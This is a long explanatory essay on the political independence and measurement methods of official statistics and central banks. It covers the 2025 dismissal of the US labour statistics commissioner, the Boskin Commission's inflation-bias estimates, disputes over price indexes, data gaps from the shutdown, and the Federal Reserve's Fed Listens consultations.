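On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier counts for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Hours later Donald Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said, without offering evidence, that the numbers were "rigged". Revisions are normal, because many employers reply too late for the first estimate. The commissioner doesn't collect or process the data.

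McEntarfer began a four-year term in January 2024 after 86 senators voted for her, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. The term gave her little protection, because by law it lasts four years "unless sooner removed".

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 to 47, in a single vote on dozens of nominees (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Matsumoto joined the bureau in 2015, though he was on leave at the White House when Trump picked him. He promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that the bureau would announce it in advance, with the research behind it.

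The bureau has kept publishing unwelcome numbers. Hours before the Senate vote, it made its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. It first reported a loss of 23,000 jobs for July 2026 and a month later revised this to a gain of 21,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kevin Hassett Says Jobs Report ‘Way Better’ Than Expected*. It then revised the gain to a loss of 10,000, according to Common Dreams' *US Added Just 29,000 Jobs, Wage Growth Hit New 5-Year Low*. Someone trying to flatter the president would be unlikely to make that second revision. The September report, released a month before the congressional elections, showed only 29,000 new jobs and a rise in unemployment to 4.2%, according to WBOI's *Economist Betsey Stevenson breaks down the gender gap in recent hiring reports* (2026).

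October's figure was much better, with 165,000 new jobs when forecasters had expected 70,000. That gap isn't suspicious by itself, because forecasters have missed by about 88,000 on average this year, in both directions, according to Mint's *US jobs report* (2026).

Former officials also see no manipulation so far. Kathy Utgoff, commissioner under George W. Bush, and Erica Groshen, commissioner under Barack Obama, told the news site Straight Arrow in spring 2026 that the data were still trustworthy. Groshen said a group of former staff and experienced users was watching the figures "like a hawk" and was in touch with people inside the bureau.

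The cuts have done more visible damage. By that spring the bureau had lost a fifth of its purchasing power since 2009 and a fifth of its workforce in 16 months. At the start of 2026, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant. It has reduced the sample for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It also has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap in its history, because a 43-day government shutdown prevented the survey. The funding problems began long before Trump's second term, under governments of both parties.

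### How outsiders detect a false figure

Cavallo's prices were convincing because they came from outside the office and had matched official inflation elsewhere. The method works best for things anyone can observe. The supermarket goods he tracked made up 28% to 49% of the official price index, depending on the country, and didn't include housing or medical care. Unemployment is even harder to check from outside, because private companies have data on their own clients or job advertisements but not on everyone looking for work.

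Published microdata, the anonymous individual answers to a survey, let outsiders recalculate the headline figure. If the weighted answers show that 6% of the labour force is unemployed but the office announces 5%, researchers will soon notice the discrepancy. This would catch the kind of tampering that Cavallo suspected, where someone changes only the total. To avoid detection, someone could falsify the answers instead, but would have to alter many records while preserving the usual patterns of age, region, hours and pay.

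Outsiders can also compare a figure with others that should move with it. National accountants use the GDP deflator to remove inflation from the value of a country's output. In Argentina it had moved closely with consumer prices since 1994, but after 2007 it rose much faster than the official price index. Cavallo points out that if the two had risen at the same slow rate, Argentina would have had to claim real growth of over 10% for several years. The government also raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, which fits Cavallo's estimate of inflation far better than the official rate.

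Small distortions are much harder to find. Suppose an official adds 20,000 jobs to the monthly change in every American employment report. The 90% margin of error for that change is about 122,000, so no single report would look wrong. After a year the total would be 240,000 too high. The bureau checks its count against employers' tax records every year and would correct the total downward, but honest corrections have been larger. Several corrections in the same direction would suggest either tampering or a fault in the method, and outsiders would need someone inside the bureau to tell them which.

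Career staff are the people most likely to know if someone tampers with the data. Utgoff said that they "would revolt", and Groshen expected mass resignations. The commissioner is the bureau's only political appointee, so anyone who wanted to falsify the figures would need the staff's help or a way around them. Argentina's government got around its staff by firing the people who ran the index. The Trump administration is moving an estimated 50,000 federal employees into a job category with weaker protection. The category is meant for people who influence policy, and Groshen fears that the government will also apply it to statisticians, who produce figures that affect policy but don't make policy themselves.

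### Losing quality without falsifying anything

None of these checks is good at catching an office that honestly publishes less and less reliable numbers. Losing a third of a random sample widens the margin of error by about 22%, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The microdata would still add up to the headline figure, and staff would have no falsification to report. A government that disliked the statistics could therefore weaken them by shrinking the sample.

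In 2026 about half of the monthly American jobs reports showed a change too small to distinguish from zero. Job growth has been unusually slow, so some of these changes would have been hard to distinguish from zero even with better funding. But shrinking samples and falling response rates make it harder to tell a stalled economy from a growing one.

Poor quality can also provoke political attacks, which make the quality worse. If fewer employers answer on time, revisions tend to be larger, and a president can call them proof of bias. People who believe him have less reason to answer the next survey. According to a report by the American Statistical Association, the share of American adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. The dismissal came between the two polls, though other events that summer may have contributed.

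John Sabelhaus, a former Fed official, worries that inconvenient data will disappear, though he knew of no plans to remove any major source. A statistical office could make such losses visible by publishing the sample size, response rate and margin of error for every major series, and by keeping a public list of the series it has stopped, with reasons. Outsiders could then see a decline in data quality early, but only the people who control the budget could reverse it.

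### Does legal independence work?

McEntarfer's term and the European code both turned out to give weaker protection than they appeared to on paper, which raises the question of whether laws on independence make much difference. Economists have studied this far more for central banks than for statistical offices, partly because they can use inflation as an outcome to compare.

In an influential early study, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) scored the central banks of 16 rich countries on their independence and compared the scores with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and averaged about 3% inflation. New Zealand and Spain had the least independent and averaged about 8%. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relationship with independence, so low inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

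The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation may instead come from public dislike of inflation. Many Germans, for example, associated inflation with 1923, when their money became worthless. A public that hates inflation will probably vote for governments that keep it low, and those governments will find it popular to leave the central bank alone. Adam Posen made a similar argument about banks and other financial firms, which he thought both opposed inflation and gave independent central banks their political support.

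Laws also differ from practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence did little to predict inflation in developing countries, while frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation. High inflation can itself lead to a governor's dismissal, so the findings don't prove that dismissals cause inflation, but they do suggest that a researcher who reads only the statute can misjudge how independent a bank is.

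After 2000, the link between central bank independence and inflation weakened among rich countries. By then most of them had independent central banks and inflation near 2%, so there was little variation to compare. A weak correlation in such data is poor evidence that independence had stopped working. But many of these countries had also adopted inflation targets, and cheap imports were holding prices down, so independence was not the only reason inflation stayed low. The surge of 2021 and 2022 showed that independent central banks can't always prevent high inflation, but we can't tell from it what would have happened under less independent ones.

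Sudden changes within one country are more informative, because public attitudes to inflation don't change overnight. In May 1997 Britain's new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates, and the long-run inflation implied by bond prices soon fell. In March 2021 Turkey's president dismissed the central bank's governor two days after a large rate rise. The central bank cut rates later that year, and inflation passed 80% in 2022. World energy prices contributed, but countries with similar energy problems had far lower inflation. Together with the older comparisons, these cases make it likely that independence lowers inflation when governments respect it, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

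American politicians are now testing how far the Fed's legal protection goes. The president can remove members of the Fed's board only "for cause", which is stronger protection than McEntarfer had. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing board member Lisa Cook over alleged false statements in mortgage applications, which she denied. She sued, and the courts let her keep working while they considered the case. In January 2026 Fed chair Jerome Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressure over interest rates. Even without a conviction, a criminal investigation can put pressure on an official whom the president isn't free to dismiss.

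An elected government can argue publicly about interest rates without attacking the central bank's independence, as long as officials who disagree with it keep their jobs. In September 2026, for example, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that low inflation could strengthen the case for holding rates steady, and added that the administration respected the Fed's independence.

### The democratic objection

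Milton Friedman asked in 1962 whether a democracy should let a body free from direct political control hold so much power. Interest rates affect who can buy a house and who loses a job, yet voters can't remove the people who set them. If voters will blame the president for a recession, his supporters can reasonably ask why he shouldn't control the decisions that might cause one.

The usual reply is that elected bodies should choose the goal and leave only the means to officials. Economists say that officials then have instrument independence but not goal independence. Bailey's defence of the Bank of England relies on this division. Politicians have a reason to give up control of interest rates, because a rate cut before an election can raise employment quickly while much of the inflation arrives after the vote. If they want more inflation, they can still change the target openly.

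This reply is convincing only if the mandate is narrow. The Fed's mandate covers both prices and jobs, so when an oil shock raises inflation and unemployment together, the Fed has to judge how many jobs to give up for a faster return to 2% inflation. No economic model can settle that, and people who expect to lose their jobs can fairly complain that they never got to vote on it.

The objection has less force against a statistical office, which doesn't decide what to do about unemployment. A legislature can decide which statistics it wants, set the budget for them, and allow the dismissal of a chief who neglects the job, all without choosing the results. Georgiou's conviction implied that a board should vote on a country's deficit, but no vote could have changed how much the state had borrowed.

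## Changing a price index without losing public trust

Measuring inflation takes more judgment than measuring a country's deficit, and honest statisticians can make different choices. They must decide how to average thousands of price changes, how to treat a television that costs more because it is better, and how to measure what homeowners pay for shelter. Pensions, tax brackets and rents are tied to the result, so a change of method moves money between people, and those who lose may suspect that this was intended.

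### The cost of a basket and the cost of living

A consumer price index measures the average change in the prices households pay. The simplest way to calculate one is to pick a basket of goods and track what it costs. A cost-of-living index measures how much more money people need to stay as well off as they were. This is usually less than the increase in the basket's cost, because people buy less of whatever has become relatively expensive.

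Suppose a household spends $50 a month on apples and $50 on pears, and apples go up by 20%. The old basket now costs $110, so a fixed-basket index, which takes the arithmetic mean of the two price changes, rises by 10%. An index that takes the geometric mean rises by about 9.5%, because √(1.2 × 1.0) is about 1.095. That is the right figure for a household that keeps spending equal amounts on the two fruits, and so buys fewer apples and more pears. A household that insists on its old quantities needs 10% more money, while one that doesn't mind which fruit it eats can switch to pears and needs no more money than before.

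Small differences in an index's annual growth compound over time. A monthly benefit of $1,000 reaches $1,806 after twenty years if it follows an index rising by 3.0% a year, and $1,457 if the index rises by 1.9%. If the cost of living really rises by 1.9% a year, a pensioner receiving $1,806 can buy about 24% more than when she retired, at the taxpayer's expense. If it really rises by 3.0%, a pensioner receiving $1,457 has lost almost a fifth of her purchasing power.

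### The Boskin Commission

In 1996, five economists estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. The Senate Finance Committee, which is responsible for Social Security, had appointed them under Michael Boskin, who had been chief economic adviser to President George H. W. Bush. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* gave a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6 points a year and divided the bias into four parts.

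| Source of upward bias | Points per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People switch between categories, such as from beef to chicken | 0.15 | New, unpublished calculations by the Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| People switch within a category, such as from one kind of apple to another | 0.25 | Calculations by the bureau's researchers |
| People move to cheaper shops | 0.10 | A study of food and fuel, extended to 40% of the index |
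| New products and better quality | 0.60 | Studies of some goods, judgement for others |

The substitution estimates were the most reliable, because the bureau's researchers could put the same prices through two formulas and compare the results. The figure for shops was less reliable. A discount store may be cheaper partly because its service is worse, and nobody knew how much of the price difference that explained.

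The estimate for quality and new products made up more than half of the total, and the evidence for it varied widely. Medical care accounted for almost a third of the estimate. Studies of heart-attack treatment and cataract surgery implied that the index overstated inflation in that category by about 4.5 points a year, and the commission used a more cautious 3 points. For food, the commission had very little research. It assumed that shoppers would pay 10% extra for the variety in a modern supermarket compared with thirty years earlier, and 20% extra for variety in fruit and vegetables. Spread over thirty years, these premiums gave biases of 0.3 and 0.6 points a year, respectively. Halving the whole quality estimate would reduce the total bias to 0.8 points, and removing it would reduce the total to 0.5.

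The bureau adopted the better-supported parts. In January 1999 it began using the geometric mean within most categories, a change it had been studying before the commission existed. It also extended statistical quality adjustment to more products. *Reconsideration of Weighting and Updating Procedures in the US CPI* (Greenlees and Williams, 2009) describes two further changes in 2002, when the bureau started updating its spending weights more often and introduced a supplementary "chained" index. The chained index accounts for consumers switching between categories, but the bureau has to revise it for up to two years as spending data arrive. The bureau once went 10 or 15 years between updates of its basket and now updates it annually, according to Pew Research Center's *Have Americans’ wages kept up with inflation?* (2026).

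The headline index still holds the basket fixed between categories. The bureau never subtracted a flat amount from the index for unmeasured quality, and Congress never passed the general cut in indexing that the commission suggested it consider.

### What the critics had right

The commission estimated that a 1.1-point bias would add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke of a $1 trillion gain over 12 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposal to Trim Inflation Index Meets an Eager, and Wary, Congress*. The economist James Galbraith had warned a year earlier about a commission appointed by the committee that controls Social Security, and when the report appeared, he argued that it would lead to lower pensions (Galbraith 1996). The commission made this criticism easy by discussing the federal budget in its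 report before explaining how the index worked.

Some of the commissioners had also reached their conclusion before they were appointed. Robert Gordon had published a long study that found an upward bias in measured prices for appliances and televisions, and Zvi Griliches had found one for prescription drugs. The commission relied on both men's work, so they were partly assessing their own research. Ten years later, Gordon himself reviewed the criticisms in *The Boskin Commission Report*.

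However, few other people had done this research, and the commission didn't always use the highest estimate. Gordon's comparison of clothing prices in Sears catalogues implied a bias of 1.9 points a year, but the commission used 1.0. Prior beliefs can't change what two formulas give for the same prices, but they matter most where the commission used judgement to fill a gap in the evidence. A sceptic could have valued supermarket variety at 2% instead of the commission's 10%, and the report had no data to refute the lower figure.

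The commission also admitted that new products benefit people unevenly, and that some consumers might wait decades to get a mobile phone or never use one. This is a problem when the index is used to adjust pensions. A retired person who never buys a computer gains nothing when computers improve, but her pension would rise more slowly if the index fully counted the improvement.

### Why sound changes look suspicious

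Quality adjustment can make the index fall even when the shelf price has risen. Suppose a shop replaces a 32-inch television at $300 with a 40-inch one at $360. The bureau compares the prices of many televisions and estimates that the larger screen is worth 25% more, so the old set would have cost $375 with a screen that size. It therefore records a fall of 4%, while the shopper sees a rise of 20%.

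This method, hedonic regression, uses market prices. Some critics have mistakenly thought that officials estimate how much people enjoy their televisions, because "hedonic" comes from the Greek word for pleasure. The method can also raise the index. For example, the bureau's adjustment for the ageing of rented homes adds at least 0.2 points a year to its shelter indexes. Greenlees and McClelland (2008), in *Addressing misconceptions about the Consumer Price Index*, calculated that the hedonic models introduced since 1998 had on balance raised measured inflation by about 0.005 points a year.

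The two bureau economists conceded part of the complaint. Someone who was happy with the small television is worse off if shops stop selling it. No consumer price index counts that loss, or the full gain to people who like having more choice.

Housing causes even more distrust because it has so much weight in the index. Until 1983 the index included house prices and mortgage interest. The bureau then switched to owners' equivalent rent, the amount that owners could get by renting out their homes, because a house is partly an investment and owners are usually pleased when its price goes up. But homeowners never pay this rent, so they can't check it against a bill. The bureau calculates it by tracking the rents that tenants pay and reweighting them to represent owner-occupied homes. Even people who follow the index closely misunderstand this. *Bad-Joke Housing CPIs, Absurd Health Insurance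 CPI Still Mar Today's CPI Report* (Richter, 2026) describes the measure as based on owners' guesses about what their homes would rent for.

The bureau applied the geometric mean only within categories, and steak and hamburger are in different ones, so the index does not assume that people switch to hamburger when steak gets too expensive. Within the steak category, the formula can even assume that people switch to filet mignon, if cheaper cuts have gone up by more. The belief that the index assumes a switch to hamburger is also common, and Econbrowser's *Shadowstats debunked* quotes a version that attributes the idea to Boskin and Alan Greenspan. It has some basis in the commission's work, which illustrated substitution with a shopper who swaps beef for chicken and wanted the index to allow for that.

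### Is true inflation far higher?

The best-known alternative figures come from Shadow Government Statistics, or ShadowStats, a website run by John Williams. They are based on the claim that changes in method since 1983 have lowered measured inflation by about 7 percentage points a year, with 3 points due to the geometric mean and 4 to the other changes.

The bureau could check the first number directly, because it had kept calculating an experimental index with the old formula. From December 1999 to December 2004, the geometric mean lowered measured inflation by 0.28 percentage points a year. A gap of 3 points would require extremely uneven price changes within a category. If ice cream went up by 30% and frozen yogurt fell by 20%, for instance, the arithmetic mean would be 5% and the geometric mean 2%. Prices would have to diverge like this in nearly every category, year after year.

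The official price index rose by 32% between April 1998 and April 2008. Greenlees and McClelland also calculated that with 7 more points a year, it would have risen by 155%.

| | April 1998 | April 2008 | 2008 price after a 155% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallon of milk | $2.67 | $3.80 | $6.81 |
| Pound of white bread | $0.86 | $1.37 | $2.20 |
| Two litres of cola | $1.07 | $1.33 | $2.72 |
| Gallon of petrol | $1.11 | $3.49 | $2.82 |
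| Median house | $132,300 | $200,700 | $337,907 |

Of the ten food and energy prices checked, only petrol and heating oil had risen by that much. If prices overall had risen that much, income per person after inflation would have fallen by more than 40% in ten years, compared with 26% in the Great Depression.

ShadowStats' *Response to BLS Article on CPI Misconceptions* (2008) objected that the government has an interest in protecting its credibility. That is true, but anyone with an old grocery receipt can check the price of milk, and the house prices came from an association of estate agents. Bloomberg's economists now also build a private index from a couple of million data points a month, including supermarket scanner and credit card data. Marketplace's *Bloomberg built its own high-frequency version of the consumer price index* (2026) reports that this index put inflation in the year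 to October 2026 at about 4.6%, which Bloomberg's chief US economist described as a little higher than the official data. If the official index understated inflation by 7 points, a private one should be above 10%.

The bureau's rebuttal is weakest on housing. Greenlees and McClelland show that owners' equivalent rent rose by 140% between 1983 and 2007, while the monthly payment on a typical house rose by 79%. But mortgage rates were unusually high in 1983, which makes the later rise in payments look small. They also cite an estimate that rental equivalence would have lowered measured inflation by 0.86 points a year from 1978 to 1982, when house prices and interest rates were both climbing. Critics are therefore right that the switch to rental equivalence can hide a painful rise in the cost of buying a home, though the effect on measured inflation is far smaller than 4 points a year.

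### How to make a change that people can check

The law leaves the method almost entirely to the executive branch. A statute quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2008) lets the Secretary of Labor publish statistics "in such manner as to him may seem wise". Public trust therefore depends on how the bureau makes a change, and it handled the switch to owners' equivalent rent well. A committee under the economist George Stigler had recommended the idea in 1961, if suitable rent data could be found. The bureau announced the change in late 1981, more than a year before it took effect, so nobody could plausibly claim it was reacting to the latest inflation figure.

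The bureau also introduced the change in stages. The index for all urban consumers switched in January 1983, but the index for wage earners, which sets Social Security increases, kept the old method until January 1985. For two years the public could compare the two methods. Interest rates fell during that time, and shelter costs rose faster under the new method than under the old one, so the change did not lower measured inflation over that period.

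Outside panels help most when they have no stake in the result. The commission proposed that an independent professional body organise a permanent group of advisers for the bureau. The same 1996 estimates would have been easier to believe if they had come from a panel like that, reporting to the bureau instead of the Senate Finance Committee.

Congress later found a more open way to save money through indexing. A 2017 tax law moved income tax brackets to the chained index, which usually rises more slowly, so tax bills gradually go up. The bureau didn't have to change its methods, and voters could see which politicians had voted for the law.

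Past errors and existing contracts are harder to deal with. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its treatment of housing, it didn't recalculate the official index for earlier years. By 1984 the wage earners' index was 4.7% higher than if it had used rental equivalence throughout. The Boskin Commission estimated that the resulting overpayments, with interest, had added $271 billion to the federal debt by 1996, but it ruled out undoing them. For researchers, the bureau publishes a separate historical series that applies current methods to past years without changing payments under existing pensions or leases.

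Britain left a faulty index in use for much longer. Its retail prices index, the RPI, uses an arithmetic mean of price changes for some goods. Suppose apples double in price while pears halve, and the next year both return to their old prices. The mean change is a 25% rise each year, so an index that chains the years together ends up 56% higher although every price is back where it started. An index using a geometric mean would end up unchanged. The problem got worse in 2010, when the Office for National Statistics changed how it collected clothing prices.

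After a consultation, the office decided in 2013 to leave the RPI's formula alone, largely because users wanted continuity. The index lost its official quality label but was still used for bonds, pensions, rail fares and student loans. The government had meanwhile switched many benefits and public pensions to the lower consumer prices index, so it tended to raise its payments by the lower index and its charges by the higher one, which suggested bad faith more than the formula did.

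In 2020 the UK Statistics Authority and the Treasury confirmed that from 2030 the Retail Prices Index (RPI) will use the methods of a newer index, which typically rises about one percentage point less per year. The change will lower future payments on existing RPI-linked bonds and pensions. The government offered bondholders no compensation, and several large pension funds challenged the decision in court and lost. Ten years' notice gave investors time to adjust, but those who had bought RPI-linked bonds expecting the old formula will still lose money. The American practice of publishing a better index under a new name avoids this problem, though payments under old contracts then stay too high until the contracts expire.

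### When the prices are missing

A statistical office can't give advance notice when data suddenly disappear. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics couldn't collect rents. It normally surveys each rented home in its sample every six months and converts the six-month change into a monthly one. Following its existing rules, it filled in the missing October rents with the same homes' rents from April, so the index recorded no change in rents.

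The bureau knew that this was unrealistic. It kept to the rule because a new method would have needed public comment and tested software, and because last-minute judgement could look like "unscientific manipulation of the data". It later calculated that other methods would have put the annual rise in owners' equivalent rent in December at between 3.63% and 3.96%, instead of the official 3.35%. Given the weight of housing in the index, the error lowered the overall inflation rate by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

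Although the bureau had avoided improvising, in January 2026 Richter still called its figures manipulated and predicted that they would hold down annual inflation until August. He was right that the published rates were too low. But the effect of the missing October rents disappeared in April, when the bureau surveyed the same homes again and all the methods gave about 3.3%. Richter also complained of an odd reading in September, which the bureau didn't examine in its comparison.

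The error was temporary and did not affect Social Security. Foster (2026) explains in *The Bureau of Labor Statistics says electricity prices rose 0.9% in October* that the 3.6% benefit increase for 2027 compares prices in the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. But a landlord whose lease followed December's inflation rate got a slightly smaller rent increase than they should have.

Less visible gaps had been growing before the shutdown, as the bureau lost staff. When it lacks the price of a cereal in Boston, it prefers to estimate the change from other cereals in Boston. If it can't, it may use the prices of cereal in other cities or of related foods in Boston, a method called different-cell imputation. Of the prices the bureau had to estimate, the share estimated this way rose from 9% in February 2025 to 36% in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for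 Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). The rise makes the index less responsive to local price changes, but it doesn't show that measured inflation was too high or too low.

The bureau also missed household spending data that autumn, but it had more time to deal with that gap. *Addressing missing consumer expenditure data due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations* (Perrins, 2026) describes how the bureau consulted expert panels and compared several methods before choosing one. It could do the same for rents now and adopt an emergency rule after public comment, while nobody knows whether the rule would raise or lower the next inflation figure.

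## Consulting the public on a central bank's strategy

A statistical office that invites comments on a draft rule can publish the draft, the comments and the final version side by side. It is harder to tell whether consultation changed a central bank's strategy, which sets out how the bank will pursue its goals. In its first public review of its strategy, in 2019, the Fed held 14 events around the country, called Fed Listens, where policymakers asked people how jobs, prices and interest rates affected them. A year later it adopted a strategy that put more emphasis on employment, which many participants would have welcomed. The Fed's records give some idea of how much the participants influenced that change.

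### How Fed Listens worked

The Fed set the limits of its 2019–20 review before consulting the public. It treated its congressional mandate and 2% inflation goal as fixed, according to *The Origins, Structure, and Results of the Federal Reserve's 2019–20 Review* (Gourio, Johannsen and López-Salido, 2025). The Fed asked whether it should make up for past misses of the inflation goal, whether it needed more policy tools, and how it could communicate better.

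Each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks then ran its own event and chose its own questions. Boston asked how important low unemployment was compared with stable prices. Dallas sent speakers its questions in advance, and they prepared their answers. Cleveland gave two questions to tables of attendees at a community development conference. The Board in Washington held another event, and the Chicago Fed hosted a research conference.

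*Fed Listens Events* (Dunn, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2019) explains that the guests came from the Fed's existing advisory councils and community networks, or from outreach for the events. They were not a random sample of the public, and most represented an organisation, such as a union, a charity, a small-business association or a community college.

The Federal Reserve streamed the events online and posted videos and written summaries. At least one Board member and one Reserve Bank president attended each event. Richard Clarida, the vice chair who led the review with Jerome Powell, went to at least six, so some of the most influential policymakers heard the guests directly.

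The rest relied more on a memo in which Dunn and three other Fed staff members condensed the 14 events into seven pages and a table. Clouse and Luecke (2019) sent it to the rate-setting committee under the title *Summary and Key Takeaways of Fed Listens Events* on 4 December 2019, six days before the committee met to discuss it. The Federal Reserve published a longer version, *Perspectives from the Public* (2020), in June 2020.

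### What the guests said

The guests talked mostly about work. Unemployment was at its lowest in 50 years, and people from poor areas said employers were finally hiring those they used to turn away. One manufacturer told the Boston Fed that he was recruiting former prisoners who had taken technical courses in jail. But many guests said the national figures didn't describe their own communities. In the part of South Dallas the Dallas Fed visited, unemployment was 10%. A panellist in Chicago said "it's always a recession" in neighbourhoods with rates of 15% to 17%.

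Some answers would have been hard to find in the statistics. When the Fed asked how changes in interest rates affected poor communities, their representatives said the question didn't apply to most people there, because they couldn't get ordinary loans at any interest rate. Businesses complained that they couldn't find workers, yet most said they were offering training or benefits instead of higher wages.

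Inflation came up less often. Guests thought it was low and liked it that way. At a few events the Fed raised the idea of pushing inflation slightly higher, and Dunn and colleagues report that guests generally had "little or no understanding" of why it would want to.

### Comparing the remarks with the strategy

We can test whether a consultation had any influence by comparing what the public said, what staff advised and what the bank changed. A change that the public wanted but staff didn't would be good evidence of influence. None of the Fed's main changes in August 2020 fits that description.

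| Change in the strategy | What guests had said | What staff had found |
|---|---|---|
| After a long period of inflation below 2%, aim for moderately more than 2% | Low inflation is good | Interest rates will probably hit their floor again, and a promise of higher inflation later could help |
| Respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum, instead of "deviations" in either direction | A strong job market is reaching people who used to be left out | Nobody knows precisely how low unemployment can go before inflation rises |
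| Call maximum employment a "broad-based and inclusive goal" | National figures hide high unemployment in poor areas | Young, less educated, Black and Hispanic workers are more likely to lose their jobs in recessions |

The first change went against what the guests wanted. The Fed's reason was that persistently low inflation leaves less room to cut interest rates in a recession. Policymakers didn't treat the guests' view as a reason to reconsider. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2019), they generally agreed that they needed to explain the 2% goal more clearly.

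The Fed also responded oddly to the advice on communication. Guests at many events asked it to use simpler language and avoid phrases such as "maximum employment and price stability". After the review, the Fed instead added charts on forecast uncertainty to its quarterly projections and published the full set sooner, which helps professional forecasters.

### Did the guests change the employment goal?

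Of all the changes, the word "shortfalls" is the one the public is most likely to have influenced. Suppose the committee thinks that unemployment can't stay below 4.5% without causing inflation, and the rate falls to 3.5%. Under the old wording, that gap alone could be a reason to raise interest rates, but under the new wording it isn't unless inflation is also rising or some other risk appears. The change is most likely to benefit the people employers hire last, and the guests had spoken at length about them.

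At least one policymaker, Board member Lael Brainard, made the connection herself. At the committee's July meeting, she said a key lesson of Fed Listens was that job gains come late to the communities with the greatest difficulties (Federal Reserve 2020, transcript). She reminded her colleagues of Juan Salgado, who ran Chicago's community colleges and had said that his mostly Black and Hispanic students were getting apprenticeships that used to be closed to them.

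However, the committee had other reasons to make the same change. Inflation had averaged about 1.35% from 2012 to 2019 even as unemployment fell, so low unemployment no longer looked like a reliable warning of inflation. John Williams of the New York Fed said that since 2012 the committee's median estimate of the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, had dropped from 2.25% to 0.5%. Brainard herself said the committee had in effect already been setting policy by shortfalls. Gourio and colleagues note that for several years before the review, staff had regularly shown policymakers simulations that penalized high unemployment but not low unemployment.

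The policymakers who heard the guests didn't all reach the same conclusion, either. Eric Rosengren, whose Boston Fed had hosted three guest panels, told the July meeting that he would have preferred to keep "deviations". He worried that if unemployment fell too low, inflation and financial instability might follow with a delay.

The minutes from December 2019 describe the feedback as "reinforcing" the case for a long expansion, which is probably about right. The guests gave policymakers vivid examples for a case the data already supported. They may well have influenced the phrase "broad-based and inclusive", but the committee would probably have moved towards "shortfalls" without them.

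The next review makes it look even less likely that consultation had a large effect. It also included Fed Listens events and left the 2% goal alone. In May 2025 Powell said that policymakers thought it appropriate to reconsider "shortfalls", and in August they dropped the word, along with the plan to make up for low inflation with higher inflation later. They kept a milder statement that employment can sometimes exceed estimates of its maximum without necessarily threatening price stability. Between the two reviews, inflation had passed 7%. Policymakers and the public both worried about jobs when inflation was low and about prices when it was high, so a strategy can match public opinion because policymakers and the public are responding to the same economy.

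Outsiders also have to wait about five years for the evidence, because the Fed delays the release of its meeting transcripts. Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026) reported the release of the 2020 transcripts in January 2026. By the time the public could read Brainard's remark, the Fed had already replaced the strategy she was defending. For a better test, each policymaker could write down a provisional view before and after the events, and the bank could publish both with the new strategy.

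### Europe, Canada and Britain

Other central banks have used different methods, but it is no easier to show that they changed a decision.

| | Who took part | How they were chosen | Was the target open to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, 2019 | Guests at 14 events | Mostly by invitation, through existing networks | No |
| ECB, 2020–21 | Nearly 4,000 people online, plus civil society groups at events | Anyone could answer online; groups by invitation | Yes |
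| Bank of Canada, before 2021 | Nearly 9,000 people online, plus focus groups | Anyone could answer online | Yes, by agreement with the government |
| Bank of England, since 2018 | Panels in 12 regions and nations | Volunteers apply | No, the government sets it |

The ECB's review shows the clearest match between a public request and a result. Many people told the ECB that official inflation left out much of what they paid for housing. ECB staff also favoured adding the costs of owning a home to the price index, and the bank recommended this in its 2021 strategy. But the ECB doesn't compile the index, and the change still hadn't happened when the bank assessed its strategy in 2025. In 2021 the ECB also replaced its old aim of "below, but close to, 2%" with a symmetric 2% target, which economists had wanted for years. The narrower 2025 assessment kept the target and made clear that the bank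 would respond forcefully or persistently to large, lasting deviations in either direction.

Canada's central bank and government renew their agreement on the inflation target every five years. Before the 2021 renewal, bank staff compared the existing target with several alternatives, including a dual mandate like the Fed's. Members of the public also answered questions online, and their main concern was the cost of living. The new agreement kept the 2% target and said that the bank would continue to support maximum sustainable employment. The word "continue" suggests that the bank saw this as existing policy, so the new wording is weak evidence that the public changed anything.

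Members of the Bank of England's panels meet its staff to discuss the economy and their own finances. The panels aren't part of a strategy review, so there is no new strategy to compare with what members said. They may still help the Bank notice problems early, but published documents don't show whether they have changed a decision.

### How a listening exercise goes wrong

Organised groups can end up representing the public. This has advantages, because someone who runs a job-training programme knows the problems of hundreds of clients. But people without an organisation, such as a self-employed driver or a middle-income family with a mortgage, are less likely to be invited. Representatives can also differ from the people they speak for. An official of a retirees' association may emphasise the interest on savings, which matters most to its wealthier members, even though half of older Americans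 live mainly on Social Security.

A second problem is that the bank may rule out the most important question in advance. A guest at a Fed Listens event could say she preferred 1% inflation, but the review would not consider changing the 2% target, even though the committee had chosen that figure itself. There is a good argument for keeping the target fixed, since doubts about it could unsettle the expectations it is meant to anchor. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said in August 2025 that his bank's next review wouldn't reconsider its 2% target either. A bank that takes this view should tell people at the start that the target is not under review.

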